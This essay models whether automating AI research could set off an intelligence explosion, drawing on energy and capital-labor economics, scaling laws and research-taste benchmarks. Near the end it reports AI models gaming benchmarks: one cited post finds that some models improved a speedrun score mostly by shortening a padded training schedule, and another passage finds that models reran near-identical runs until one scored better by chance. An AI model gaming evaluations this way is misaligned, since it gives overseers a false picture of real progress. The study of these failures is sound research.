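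Over longer periods, businesses did adapt. In Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson's *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), energy-saving technology barely improved from 1949 to 1973, while fuel was cheap, and then improved quickly. Fossil energy use per worker rose in step with output per worker until the early 1970s and has fallen since. Technology that saves capital and labor tended to improve more slowly when energy-saving technology improved faster, as Kennedy's trade-off implies.

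Some of this adaptation may have come from adopting existing technology rather than inventing it. When the short-run elasticity is close to zero, the calculation counts nearly every fall in energy use per unit of output as better technology. A factory that installs an efficient boiler already on the market for years would count the same as one that designs a new boiler. The same distinction applies to AI labs, which may be able to adopt a known method or may have to discover one.

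It is also unclear how much of the improvement was a response to scarcity. Känzig and Williamson estimate that energy price shocks explain about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology after eight years. Most of the rest came from sudden gains in efficiency unrelated to prices, which they link to government programs such as Energy Star. Price shocks mattered most in the 1970s, so looking only at the break in 1973 would overstate the role of scarcity. Even in that decade, the shocks also reduced output and crowded out other kinds of innovation.

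### Whether the long-run elasticity reached one

If the long-run elasticity between energy and other inputs is one, energy's share of income should have no long-run trend, even if its price keeps rising. Hassler and colleagues saw no obvious trend in the postwar data, and concluded in 2012 that they couldn't rule out an elasticity of one over the very long run. The share also settles at a constant level in their growth model, but that result follows from the model's structure, in which a fixed number of researchers divide their time between saving energy and saving other inputs, rather than from a separate measurement.

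The data can't precisely distinguish a long-run elasticity of 0.8 from one of 1. Fossil fuel prices rose by about 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2018, roughly tripling after inflation. If the elasticity were 0.8, a threefold price increase would raise energy's share of income by about a quarter, for example from 3% to 3.7%. The oil shocks moved the share by much more than that within a few years, so a trend of this size would be hard to see. In a lab with unlimited AI labor, however, the difference between the two elasticities would be large. With equal weights on labor and compute, σ = 0.8 implies a ceiling of 16 times today's pace, while σ = 1 implies no ceiling.

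Hassler and colleagues' forecasts for the energy share also changed greatly between versions. The 2012 paper put it near one half in the long run if the economy has no alternative to oil. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, put fossil energy's share at a little below 10%, and at 100% without energy-saving innovation. The conclusion that invention keeps energy's share from reaching 100% held up better than the estimate of where the share would settle.

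### What slow adaptation costs

Climate economists have often assumed a Cobb–Douglas function for energy, reasoning that climate change is a long-run problem and the long-run elasticity is about one. Casey (2018), in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, tested how much error this causes. In Casey's model, businesses need a fixed amount of energy per unit of output until they improve their equipment, and higher energy prices lead them to invest in those improvements. Both this model and the Cobb–Douglas one match the stable energy share in US data from 1971 to 2014, but only Casey's has the near-zero short-run elasticity.

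Casey then applied the same energy taxes to both models. Taxes that cut energy use by 40% between 2005 and 2055 in the Cobb–Douglas model fell 15 percentage points short of that target in the model with gradual adaptation. Over a century, cumulative energy use was 24% higher with gradual adaptation, and twice as much consumption was lost. The published version of Casey's paper also concludes that the Cobb–Douglas function overstates how much energy the taxes would save.

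Forethought's forecasts of a software intelligence explosion make a similar assumption by setting σ to one from the start. If labs adapt gradually, these forecasts will overstate early progress even if σ is one in the long run. The error could be much larger than 24%, because the explosion is forecast to take months or a few years, while Casey's economy had a century to adjust.

Casey also finds that adaptation weakens the incentive to adapt further. A sudden improvement in energy efficiency cuts energy use at first, but it also lowers spending on energy, which makes further efficiency research less worthwhile. In the 2018 version, later increases in energy use eventually cancelled out the initial savings. Something similar could happen in an AI lab. In the example with 900 times the labor and σ = 0.71, a compute-saving improvement is worth about 15 times as much as a labor-improving one.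 After a tenfold gain in experiment efficiency, the next compute-saving improvement would still be worth about 6 times as much.

Casey also finds that if energy taxes keep rising, energy's share of spending may settle at a permanently higher level, because businesses are always catching up with the latest increase. That could matter for automated research, where labor might grow every month. Even a lab that would eventually adapt fully to a single jump in labor could remain short of compute for as long as its AI workforce kept growing.

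### Capital and labor

Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are much more numerous, and they also disagree. *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?* (Knoblach and Stöckl, 2019) collects 852 of them for the US economy from 49 studies. Most lie between zero and a little above one, with a peak around 0.9 to 1, but many are near 0.3 or 0.7. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of equation. Several studies that used both equations got higher values from the one for labor than from the one for capital.

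If adaptation takes years, long-run estimates of the elasticity should be higher than short-run ones. Oberfield and Raval found this within factories, although their long-run estimate was only 0.34. Chirinko and Mallick filtered short-lived fluctuations out of data on 35 US industries to isolate the long-run relationship, and still estimated only about 0.4 (*The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, 2017).

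Two meta-analyses also reject an elasticity of one. Knoblach, Rößler and Zwerschke (2020) adjusted 2,419 US estimates for differences in method and estimated a long-run elasticity for the whole economy of between 0.45 and 0.87. If research labor and compute had equal weights, that range would allow a ceiling on the pace of AI research anywhere from under 2 to about 100 times today's, so it does little to narrow the dispute.

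*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) gathered 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor from 121 studies. The estimates averaged 0.9, but the average fell to 0.3 after the paper corrected for publication bias and two common problems of method. Publication bias accounted for at least half of the drop. Researchers tend to discard estimates that chance has pushed below zero, because a negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but they keep those that chance has pushed too high, which makes the published average too high.

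These results seem to conflict with the energy studies, in which the long-run elasticity seems to be close to one, partly because the two sets of studies treat invention differently. Suppose wages rise and engineers respond by designing machines that need fewer workers. Economists estimating the capital–labor elasticity typically try to separate this change in technology from substitution, whereas the long-run energy figure includes it. *Production technology estimates and balanced growth* (Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2015) shows that the choice of how to model technology can substantially bias the estimated elasticity. Its US estimate is well below one when the model allows capital and labor to improve at different rates.

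The broader measure, which includes invention as well as substitution, is more useful for forecasting automated research because a lab benefits from saving compute either way. The capital–labor estimates are therefore probably too low for this purpose. But the broader measure can be too high, since it can include inventions that would have happened without the scarcity.

Stable income shares over the long run also offer some support for an elasticity of one. León-Ledesma and Satchi note that capital and labor have each received a roughly constant share of US income since 1929, despite large fluctuations. They built a model in which the elasticity is below one in the short run and equal to one in the long run, and it matched the short- and medium-run movements of labor's share well. Shares would also be stable if the elasticity were always below one and all technical progress made labor more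 productive, though León-Ledesma and Satchi find that assumption hard to justify.

### From a threefold change to a thousandfold one

The energy and capital–labor studies give fairly good evidence that adaptation raises the elasticity, but only for changes like the threefold rise in US energy prices, which are far smaller than those automation would bring. By Casey's figures, US energy efficiency improved by about 2% a year between 1971 and 2014, or 2.3-fold in total. A lab with 900 times the labor and the same chips would have to make its experiments 900 times more efficient to restore its original balance between labor and compute, which would take roughly 350 years at that rate.

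AI research can probably adapt much faster. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, as it did in Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, a 900-fold gain would take about two and a half years. But nobody knows whether gains on such small tasks would continue through ten doublings.

The energy record before 1973 helps Davidson's case. Businesses made almost no progress in saving energy for more than two decades, and someone who studied them in 1970 might have concluded that they couldn't, when in fact they had little reason to try. Labs today may likewise have little reason to try labor-heavy research methods. The comparison isn't exact, because AI researchers have been making algorithms more efficient all along. Unlike energy users in 1973, labs may already have found many of the easier savings.

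Automated AI research would also have a different supply of inventors. In Hassler and colleagues' model, the number of researchers is fixed, so assigning more of them to saving energy slows progress elsewhere. In their calibration, doubling the number of researchers who work on energy raises the yearly improvement in energy efficiency by 89%. A lab with millions of AI researchers could assign far more of them to saving compute without neglecting other work.

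Those researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, whereas an engineer designing a more efficient boiler in 1975 used very little of the country's oil. In Casey's model and in that of Hassler and colleagues, research uses no energy, so an energy shortage does not hinder the search for remedies.

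## Whether more efficient experiments count as substitution

A lab can get more research out of the same chips by putting more labor into planning, so that it needs fewer experiments, or by reducing the compute each experiment needs, for example with code that trains the same model on half the chips. Planning substitutes labor for compute, while more efficient code is compute-augmenting progress, which can happen at any σ. If the extra researchers left, the lab would go back to running more experiments, but the more efficient code would still work.

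With h again standing for the efficiency of experiments, the CES formula becomes

Y = [α(hK)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

More planning raises labor (L), and faster code raises the efficiency of experiments (h). Abundant labor can also raise h, because writing faster code takes labor, so it is easy to confuse substituting labor for compute with making experiments more efficient. Suppose a lab has σ = 0.71 and equal weights on labor and compute. If its labor grows a thousandfold and its experiments become ten times as efficient, research speeds up 39-fold. An observer who counts only chips and researchers would calculate a σ of 1.04 and conclude that compute will never limit the lab. If labor then grew another thousandfold with no further gain in efficiency, the observer would expect research to run at 2,300 times its original pace, but it would run at only 55 times that pace.

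In his note for Forethought, Davidson suggests accounting for experiments needing less compute as algorithms improve by either raising ρ or keeping it the same and using the number of experiments as the input instead of compute. The two options lead to different forecasts. A higher ρ implies that more labor will keep speeding up research even if the compute needed per experiment stops falling. Counting experiments is safer because the forecaster then has to say how much less compute each one will need.

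### Which experiments get cheaper

Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for its largest training run and another 100 for experiments, each 1% of the size of that run. It can run 100 experiments. If its algorithms become ten times as efficient, it can repeat the old experiments on equally capable models with a tenth of a unit each, so it can run 1,000 of them. But its next large run will also use the new algorithms, and will produce a model that would once have taken 1,000 units. An experiment at 1% of that run still takes one unit, so the lab can still run only 100 near-frontier experiments.

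If researchers can still learn what they need to know about the new models from low-compute experiments on less capable ones, h has risen tenfold. Otherwise, it hasn't risen at all. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that the limited data available rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments have to.

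A lab could avoid the problem for a while by continuing to train models about as capable as today's, using less compute each time. Its experiments would then need less compute too. This would give it many more AI researchers, though not smarter ones. Later it could use that workforce and all its chips to develop much more capable models, but it would then need near-frontier experiments again.

Even with a frozen frontier, small experiments may gain less from better algorithms than large training runs do. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, is 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. At those rates, small runs become only 2.8 times as efficient in the time it takes frontier runs to become ten times as efficient. But labs may have found algorithms that favor large runs because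 they kept scaling up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab with fixed compute might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs.

### Efficiency at thinking and at experimenting

In Whitfill and Wu's growth equation, better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers but don't make its experiments cheaper. That is why a σ below one rules out an explosion unless φ is above one. In an online discussion of the model, a commenter objected that better software would increase both inputs, and proposed tracking two technologies. Let A_T be efficiency at thinking, A_E efficiency at experimenting, and M the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Leaving out constants, the equations are

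dA_T/dt = A_T^(φ_T) · F(A_E·K, A_T·M)^λ

dA_E/dt = A_E^(φ_E) · F(A_E·K, A_T·M)^λ

F is the same CES function as before. If φ is below one for both technologies, each has a rate of return, λ/(1 − φ), which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress then explodes under these conditions:

- If σ is below one, the returns to thinking and to experimenting must both exceed one.
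- If σ equals one, their average must exceed one, with weights of 1 − α on thinking and α on experimenting.
- If σ is above one, it is enough for either to exceed one.

Whitfill worked out the cases with σ above and below one. If experiments never become more efficient, the return to experimenting is zero, and the conditions match those in Whitfill and Wu's paper. Progress can therefore accelerate even when σ is below one, but only if research makes experiments more efficient fast enough. Suppose the returns are 1.5 for thinking and 0.8 for experimenting, with equal weights. Progress would explode at σ = 1, where the average return is 1.15, but not at σ = 0.9.

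Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to AI software research as a whole. If thinking and experimenting both had returns that high, progress would explode at any σ. But those estimates don't separate the two, and the returns to experimenting may be much lower. Tadepalli's main estimate is that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls 3.2-fold a year, which is faster than either of the pretraining rates. If labor and compute are complements, the slower improvement in experiments would eventually determine the overall rate of progress.

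The next table applies the two-technology model to a lab with 900 times today's labor, a σ of 0.71, equal weights and λ = 1. Algorithms currently improve threefold a year, and in every row the lab starts at 4.8 times today's pace.

| Efficiency of experiments | φ | Software progress in the first year | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never improves | 0 | 1.7 years' worth | 0.8 times today's |
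| Improves as fast as thinking | 0 | 4.8 years' worth | 4.8 times |
| Improves as fast as thinking, with φ adjusted to fit the past | −0.5 | 2.4 years' worth | 1.3 times |

If experiments become more efficient as fast as thinking does, the first year brings almost 5.2 years' worth of progress, the amount it would bring with σ = 1 and no gain in experiment efficiency. But this comparison overstates the benefit of more efficient experiments, because if better algorithms will make experiments more efficient in the future, they presumably did so in the past, and past data already include that gain.

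In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have each tripled every year. If each experiment also needed a third as much compute as the year before, effective experimental compute grew ninefold a year, and total research effort grew about fivefold instead of threefold. That larger effort produced the same progress, so the difficulty of finding new ideas must have risen faster than φ = 0 implies. The last row of the table corrects for this by lowering φ to −0.5, which removes about three quarters of the gain. A forecast that adds more efficient experiments to an equation fitted without them counts part of their benefit twice.

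### Two histories that fit the same data

Past spending might seem to show how much of the change came from substitution and how much from changes in h. With the efficiency term included, a lab that minimizes its costs chooses

K/L = [α/(1 − α) · w/r]^σ · h^(σ − 1)

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. The data give K/L and w/r for each year, but σ and h are both unknown. Suppose that over some period wages rise 100-fold relative to the price of compute, and labs come to use 1,000 times as much compute per researcher. Compute spending rises from a tenth of the wage bill to the same amount as the wage bill. At least two histories fit these figures exactly:

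| | Experiments stay the same size | Experiments grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Rise in compute per researcher due to prices | 1,000-fold | 10-fold |
| Rise due to larger experiments | none | 100-fold |
| Pace if labor now grows 1,000-fold on fixed chips | 166 times today's | 2 times today's |

In the first history, compute became cheap and labs readily substituted it for researchers. In the second, labor and compute are strong complements, but a useful experiment takes 10,000 times as much compute as it used to, so labs had to buy far more. Growth of that size is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which compounds to 10,000-fold in about six years. Whitfill and Wu's two regressions, one for raw compute and one for near-frontier experiments, correspond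 to these two assumptions about h.

Data on the pace of research wouldn't settle the question either, because a change in how hard ideas are to find could account for any difference between the two histories. This is a general problem in economics. In *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved that how much of the change in inputs came from substitution, and how much from biased technical change (progress that favors one input over the other), can't be determined from a history of input ratios and spending shares.

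Economists deal with this result by making assumptions about technology, and those assumptions can determine the answer. Antràs (2004), in *Is the U.S. Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?*, gives an example from US data for 1948 to 1998. Capital per worker rose steadily, while capital and labor kept roughly constant shares of income. If technology improved both inputs equally, only an elasticity of one could produce that pattern, so any method that assumes equal improvement will give an estimate close to one even if the true value is much lower. Antràs got estimates near one with this assumption, but most of his estimates were significantly below one when he let the efficiency of capital and of labor grow at different steady rates.

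Assuming that h changes at a steady rate helps because a sudden change in prices then stands out against the trend. If chips get twice as expensive for a year and labs barely change how many they use per researcher, σ is probably low, even if h is slowly changing. This works less well if the price of compute mostly falls steadily, and it fails if h changes suddenly, for example when a new training method needs much larger experiments.

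In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* (2010), León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman are more optimistic. They tested estimation methods on simulated data with a known elasticity. Estimating the production function together with the conditions for choosing inputs worked better than estimating a single equation, especially when the variables were measured relative to a common baseline. Whitfill and Wu use a single equation, for the choice of inputs. Adding the production function would require data on how fast each lab's algorithms improve, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the biggest unknowns.

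The problem would disappear if labs faced different prices for reasons unrelated to their technology. Studies of factories use differences in local wages for this, but the leading AI labs compete for many of the same chips and researchers. The randomized experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest would create such differences inside a lab.

### Whether progress is accelerating now

The CES formula describes how labor and compute combine to produce progress at a single moment, whereas an intelligence explosion is a feedback process that plays out over time. Some people argued in 2026 that the debate had therefore focused too much on σ. Even if adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips does little this month, better algorithms might keep making the same chips and researchers more productive. On this view, the most important unknown is how much each improvement in algorithms increases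 the effectiveness of AI researchers, which nobody has measured and which has no historical precedent.

The argument that σ alone can't determine whether there will be an explosion is correct, but the equation behind it gives labor and compute fixed exponents, as a Cobb–Douglas function does. The equation therefore assumes that σ equals one and that labor's contribution never fades, which is what skeptics dispute. Whitfill and Wu avoid these assumptions by putting the CES function inside an equation for feedback.

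Cunningham and colleagues separate whether progress is accelerating now from how long the acceleration will last. The first depends only on how research currently responds to better AI. In their calibration, acceleration would sustain itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, raised research effort by at least 15%. One point is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the higher scorer.

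They estimate that the actual figure has averaged about 9% since February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the best Claude models gained 16 points over roughly the same period, which works out to 9% per point. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, so the true average may be lower. But the response was growing over the period, so the latest figure could be higher than the average.

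The elasticity σ determines how quickly the effect of extra labor on research speed fades as labor becomes abundant. Suppose two labs have a fixed number of chips and the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.6. In both, 1% more labor initially speeds up research by 0.5%, and progress accelerates as long as that figure stays above 0.4%. The labs accelerate equally at first, but acceleration ends once labor has grown 2.8-fold in the lab with σ = 0.71 and 58-fold in the lab with σ = 0.91. If the compute needed per experiment instead fell as fast as AI labor grew, the figure would stay at 0.5% and both labs would keep accelerating.

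## Whether small experiments and predictions can replace large experiments

The compute needed for each experiment can keep falling only if researchers find ways to learn about large models without training them. Small runs made up 87% of Kyutai's runs but used only 11% of its compute, so labor can't replace much experimental compute unless it replaces large runs.

### Extrapolating from small runs

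A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size or training compute. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to larger models. Performance here usually means loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. A common form is

loss = E + k · C^(−a)

where C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and k and a come from the fit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated a at 0.093 for transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. At that value, ten times the compute removes 19% of the loss above E.

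Chan and colleagues write that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales and could plausibly find better ways to do it. But a small error in the scaling exponent a becomes a large error in the prediction when researchers extrapolate to much more compute. Suppose two training methods do equally well in a small run, but a is 0.093 for one and 0.088 for the other. After a millionfold increase in compute, the method with the lower exponent needs 2.2 times as much compute to match the other. To choose between them, a lab has to measure a difference of about 5% in a. The exponent also depends on the setup. An influential 2022 study got 0.154 with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens.

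Researchers can also tune settings on small models and transfer them to large ones. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, usually has a different best value at each size. Gundlach and colleagues found the best value at several sizes and fitted a smooth curve through those values. Another method rescales a network's initial weights and updates according to its width, so the best learning rate stays about the same as the network grows. These methods could save a lot of compute, since design and tuning took 71% of Kyutai's compute.

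Conclusions drawn from small models can fail at larger scale, as happened with the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. Those laws implied that developers should put most of any extra compute into bigger models instead of more data. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind concluded that model size and data should grow equally. Later work, which Gundlach and colleagues summarize, traced the mistake partly to how small Kaplan's models were. Kaplan's team did not count embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token. These are a tiny share of a frontier model's parameters, but 58% of those in a 33.5-million-parameter model from a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published. The team also used a fixed-length warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises, and it took up too much of the shortest runs.

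The two sets of laws roughly agree at the sizes Kaplan tested, so more runs of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved efficiency 3.7-fold for a typical notable model of 2023, assuming developers had been following the earlier advice.

### Improvements that grow with scale

Earlier research had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by switching individual improvements on and off in a small transformer. Most raised efficiency less than twofold. Together, the tested improvements made a small transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers raised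 the total to 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. When they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly what a typical notable model used in 2023, the advantage reached 352-fold, even for an early transformer trained with Kaplan's mix of model size and data. The other improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the correction to Kaplan's scaling laws accounted for 88% of that total.

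The rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, come from these findings. Over 11 years, 1.5-fold a year compounds to just under 100-fold, which matches the small-scale result, and 2.5-fold compounds to about 24,000-fold, close to the earlier estimate of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, which follows the trend among notable models rather than the very largest ones, gives 2.1-fold a year. Even that rate leaves a 40-fold gap between small and large models after 11 years.

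This limits small experiments because a change that would greatly improve a frontier model may look unimpressive in a small one, as in Davidson's example of mixture of experts. It might even make small models worse and help only at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a shortage of compute would then make such improvements harder to discover as well as harder to use.

A lab can learn more by running the same comparison at several small sizes than at one. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than 29 million parameters but still found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Their curves imply a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels, compared with earlier estimates of 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold. The small runs thus showed which architecture was better and roughly how much better it was. They would have failed only if the advantage had been absent or too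 small to notice at every size tested.

Many improvements also don't depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues removed a set of post-2017 changes from their transformer, including its newer activation function, normalization and way of encoding word order, its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as before. A lab could have tested those changes on small models and kept most of the benefit at larger sizes. But it would have had to test them together, because their individual gains overlap. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

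Another figure suggests that progress at small scale may have been faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, but it is still about fifty times the size of the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained. Cunningham and colleagues credit the whole drop to algorithms, but faster chips also reduce training time.

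Data can be harder to test at small scale than architectures. Suppose a filter keeps the best 1% of a collection of ten trillion tokens. That leaves 100 billion tokens, which is enough to train a small model very well. A frontier model would run out and have to repeat them or use worse data. The filter that works best in small runs may therefore be too strict for large ones.

### Stopping runs early

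A lab can also start many large runs and stop most of them before they finish. In one common method, a lab with eight candidates trains each for an eighth of a full run, keeps the best half, doubles their training, and repeats until one candidate completes a full run. This takes the compute of 2.5 full runs instead of 8. With 1,024 candidates it takes 6 full runs, and each further doubling of the number of candidates adds only half a run.

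This method could make use of abundant labor, because AI researchers could propose a thousand times as many ideas and test them with the compute of five more full runs. With 1,024 candidates, each gets only a thousandth of a full run before half of them are dropped, so the method fails if the best candidate starts slowly. For example, a run with a high learning rate can look worse than the others until the rate is lowered near the end. If researchers can't learn anything from a run until it is 1% complete, testing 100,000 ideas takes the compute of at least 1,000 full runs.

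AI models doing research don't yet make full use of early stopping. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through. When it did cancel runs, it was usually because of bugs. When they kept Opus 5.0 thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run.

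### Choosing better experiments

TasteVal measures skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, while a separate AI agent writes the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on this benchmark. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and gave them the same coding agent as Claude and the same 40 hours on one chip. At least two experts tried each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline.

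A multiplier of 2.3 is roughly equivalent to Opus 5.5 matching the human baseline in 17 hours instead of 40. The confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because results differ a lot between tasks. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5, including the chip, and $9,123 for a human.

The 2.3 figure measures time saved on a single chip, so it doesn't imply that a lab could do the same research with less than half its chips. A researcher who runs one experiment at a time can learn from each result before choosing the next, whereas a large cluster runs many experiments before anyone has seen the results.

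Models' final scores have also improved much more slowly than their compute efficiency. The scores, measured relative to the human baseline, have doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Since December 2025, final scores have therefore risen only about 15% with each doubling of compute efficiency. When extra experiments add little to the score, a slightly better researcher can reach a given score much sooner without achieving a much higher final score.

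*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with much less impressive results. Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new post-training technique (a way to improve a model after its main training) that would match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

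GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains by a generous estimate, but it slowed training. Adjusting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%, and the method seems to be copied from techniques the model had already learned. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Improve a given score | Invent a training method |
| Compute per attempt | 40 GPU-hours | 3,000 GPU-hours |
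| Model's role | Designs and interprets experiments | Carries out the whole project |
| Human comparison | Best of at least two experts with the same budget | A published method |
| Best result | 2.3 times the human efficiency | 15% of the human gain |

TasteVal measures how much compute a model needs to get a result that skilled people can get in a few days. Epoch AI's test measures whether a model can make a publishable discovery and do all the work leading to it. A model could do very well on TasteVal and poorly on Epoch AI's test, since none of the TasteVal submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component.

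Epoch AI's comparison is also much tougher, because SDPO is a success picked from a field full of failed attempts. No human researchers tried the task with the same budget, and most would probably not have discovered anything as good. The test had only one target method, so it is weak evidence about how often AI can make discoveries in general.

Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they still didn't fully match it, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial reimplementation. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly.

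Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improved little with 75 times TasteVal's compute budget. Both spent some of it repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. If a lab tries a useless method ten times, the best result will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. In TasteVal, the strongest human participants avoided this mistake by first measuring how much results varied between identical training runs and then ignoring improvements smaller than that, but Fable 5.1 rarely made this check.

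### Predicting which idea will work

A reliable prediction can make it unnecessary to run an experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas from published papers, labeled with which idea performed better. They tested it on 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Using a system that searched older papers, it picked the better idea 77% of the time. Without the extra training, leading models did no better than chance.

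*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that a model with only 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% at forecasting which of two research ideas would do better, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The paper used results from public leaderboards and left out pairs with close results, so even the pairs it labeled hard were about one standard deviation apart. Labs often have to choose between ideas that are much closer than that.

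Accuracy was lower on tests that were more like a lab's real decisions. Wen and colleagues' system was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, some of them proposed by AI. On 45 difficult pairs from language research, it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five human experts scored 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, so chance could explain much of it.

To see what such a filter could save, suppose that one idea in 100 works, that the filter is equally accurate on good and bad ideas, and that the lab tests only the ideas that pass.

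| Accuracy | Ideas needed per success | Experiments needed per success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 |
| 64% | 156 | 57 |
| 77% | 130 | 31 |
| 90% | 111 | 12 |
| 99% | 101 | 2 |

At 77%, the lab has to come up with 30% more ideas but needs less than a third of the experiments. This substitutes labor for compute, since a small model can compare tens of thousands of pairs in the time a one-hour experiment takes. But the lab can't get below 31 experiments by adding more ideas unless the filter also becomes more accurate.

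Adding more judges may not make predictions more accurate. When Wen and colleagues' five experts voted, they were no more accurate than chance, even though the best expert on each topic was right 60% of the time. Judges who share misconceptions will make the same mistakes however many of them there are, and this could also be true of a million copies of one AI model.

A model's agreement with experts is a poor measure of how accurately it predicts which ideas will work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge pairs of AI safety proposals and found that Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans. But if experts often can't tell which idea will work, as in Wen and colleagues' study, even a model that always agreed with them might save no compute.

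Filtering also depends on having good ideas to choose from. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which AI models wrote from the literature available in 2025, with work published in the same fields in 2026. The models picked broad directions similar to those of human researchers but fell far behind them on concrete approaches and expected success. If AI proposals succeed less often, each success takes more experiments at any given level of filter accuracy.

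Some decisions depend on how much an experiment would improve the results, as well as on which idea would win. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments. Guessing the run's previous score gives an error of 0.61, while a perfect predictor would still have an error of about 0.21 because of randomness. The best models have closed half of that gap. On the current trend, models would close 90% of it by October 2030, so compute efficiency on TasteVal has been improving much faster than the ability to predict results.

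### Cheap surrogates

A surrogate benchmark is a small problem that researchers solve in place of an expensive one. For example, Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents speed up the training of a language model with 124 million parameters. The baseline method takes 3,290 steps to reach a target loss, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. The winning changes are mostly to the optimizer, the procedure that updates the model during training. These changes might transfer to larger models, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of one standard optimizer over another was about the same at every model size they tried.

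Researchers can repeat experiments far more often with small models than with large ones. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a race to train a small image classifier in which each solution ran 200 times to average out chance. The gains may be weak evidence about large models. Fable introduced new ideas, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved mostly by shortening a padded training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, which is useful only for that benchmark.

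AI researchers may also have to build their own surrogates, because a lab often has no clean measure of what it wants. On four TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and told two models only that it existed. Both models built their own evaluation sets. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score badly. Compute efficiency fell by about half for both models, from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human baseline for Opus 5.0. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

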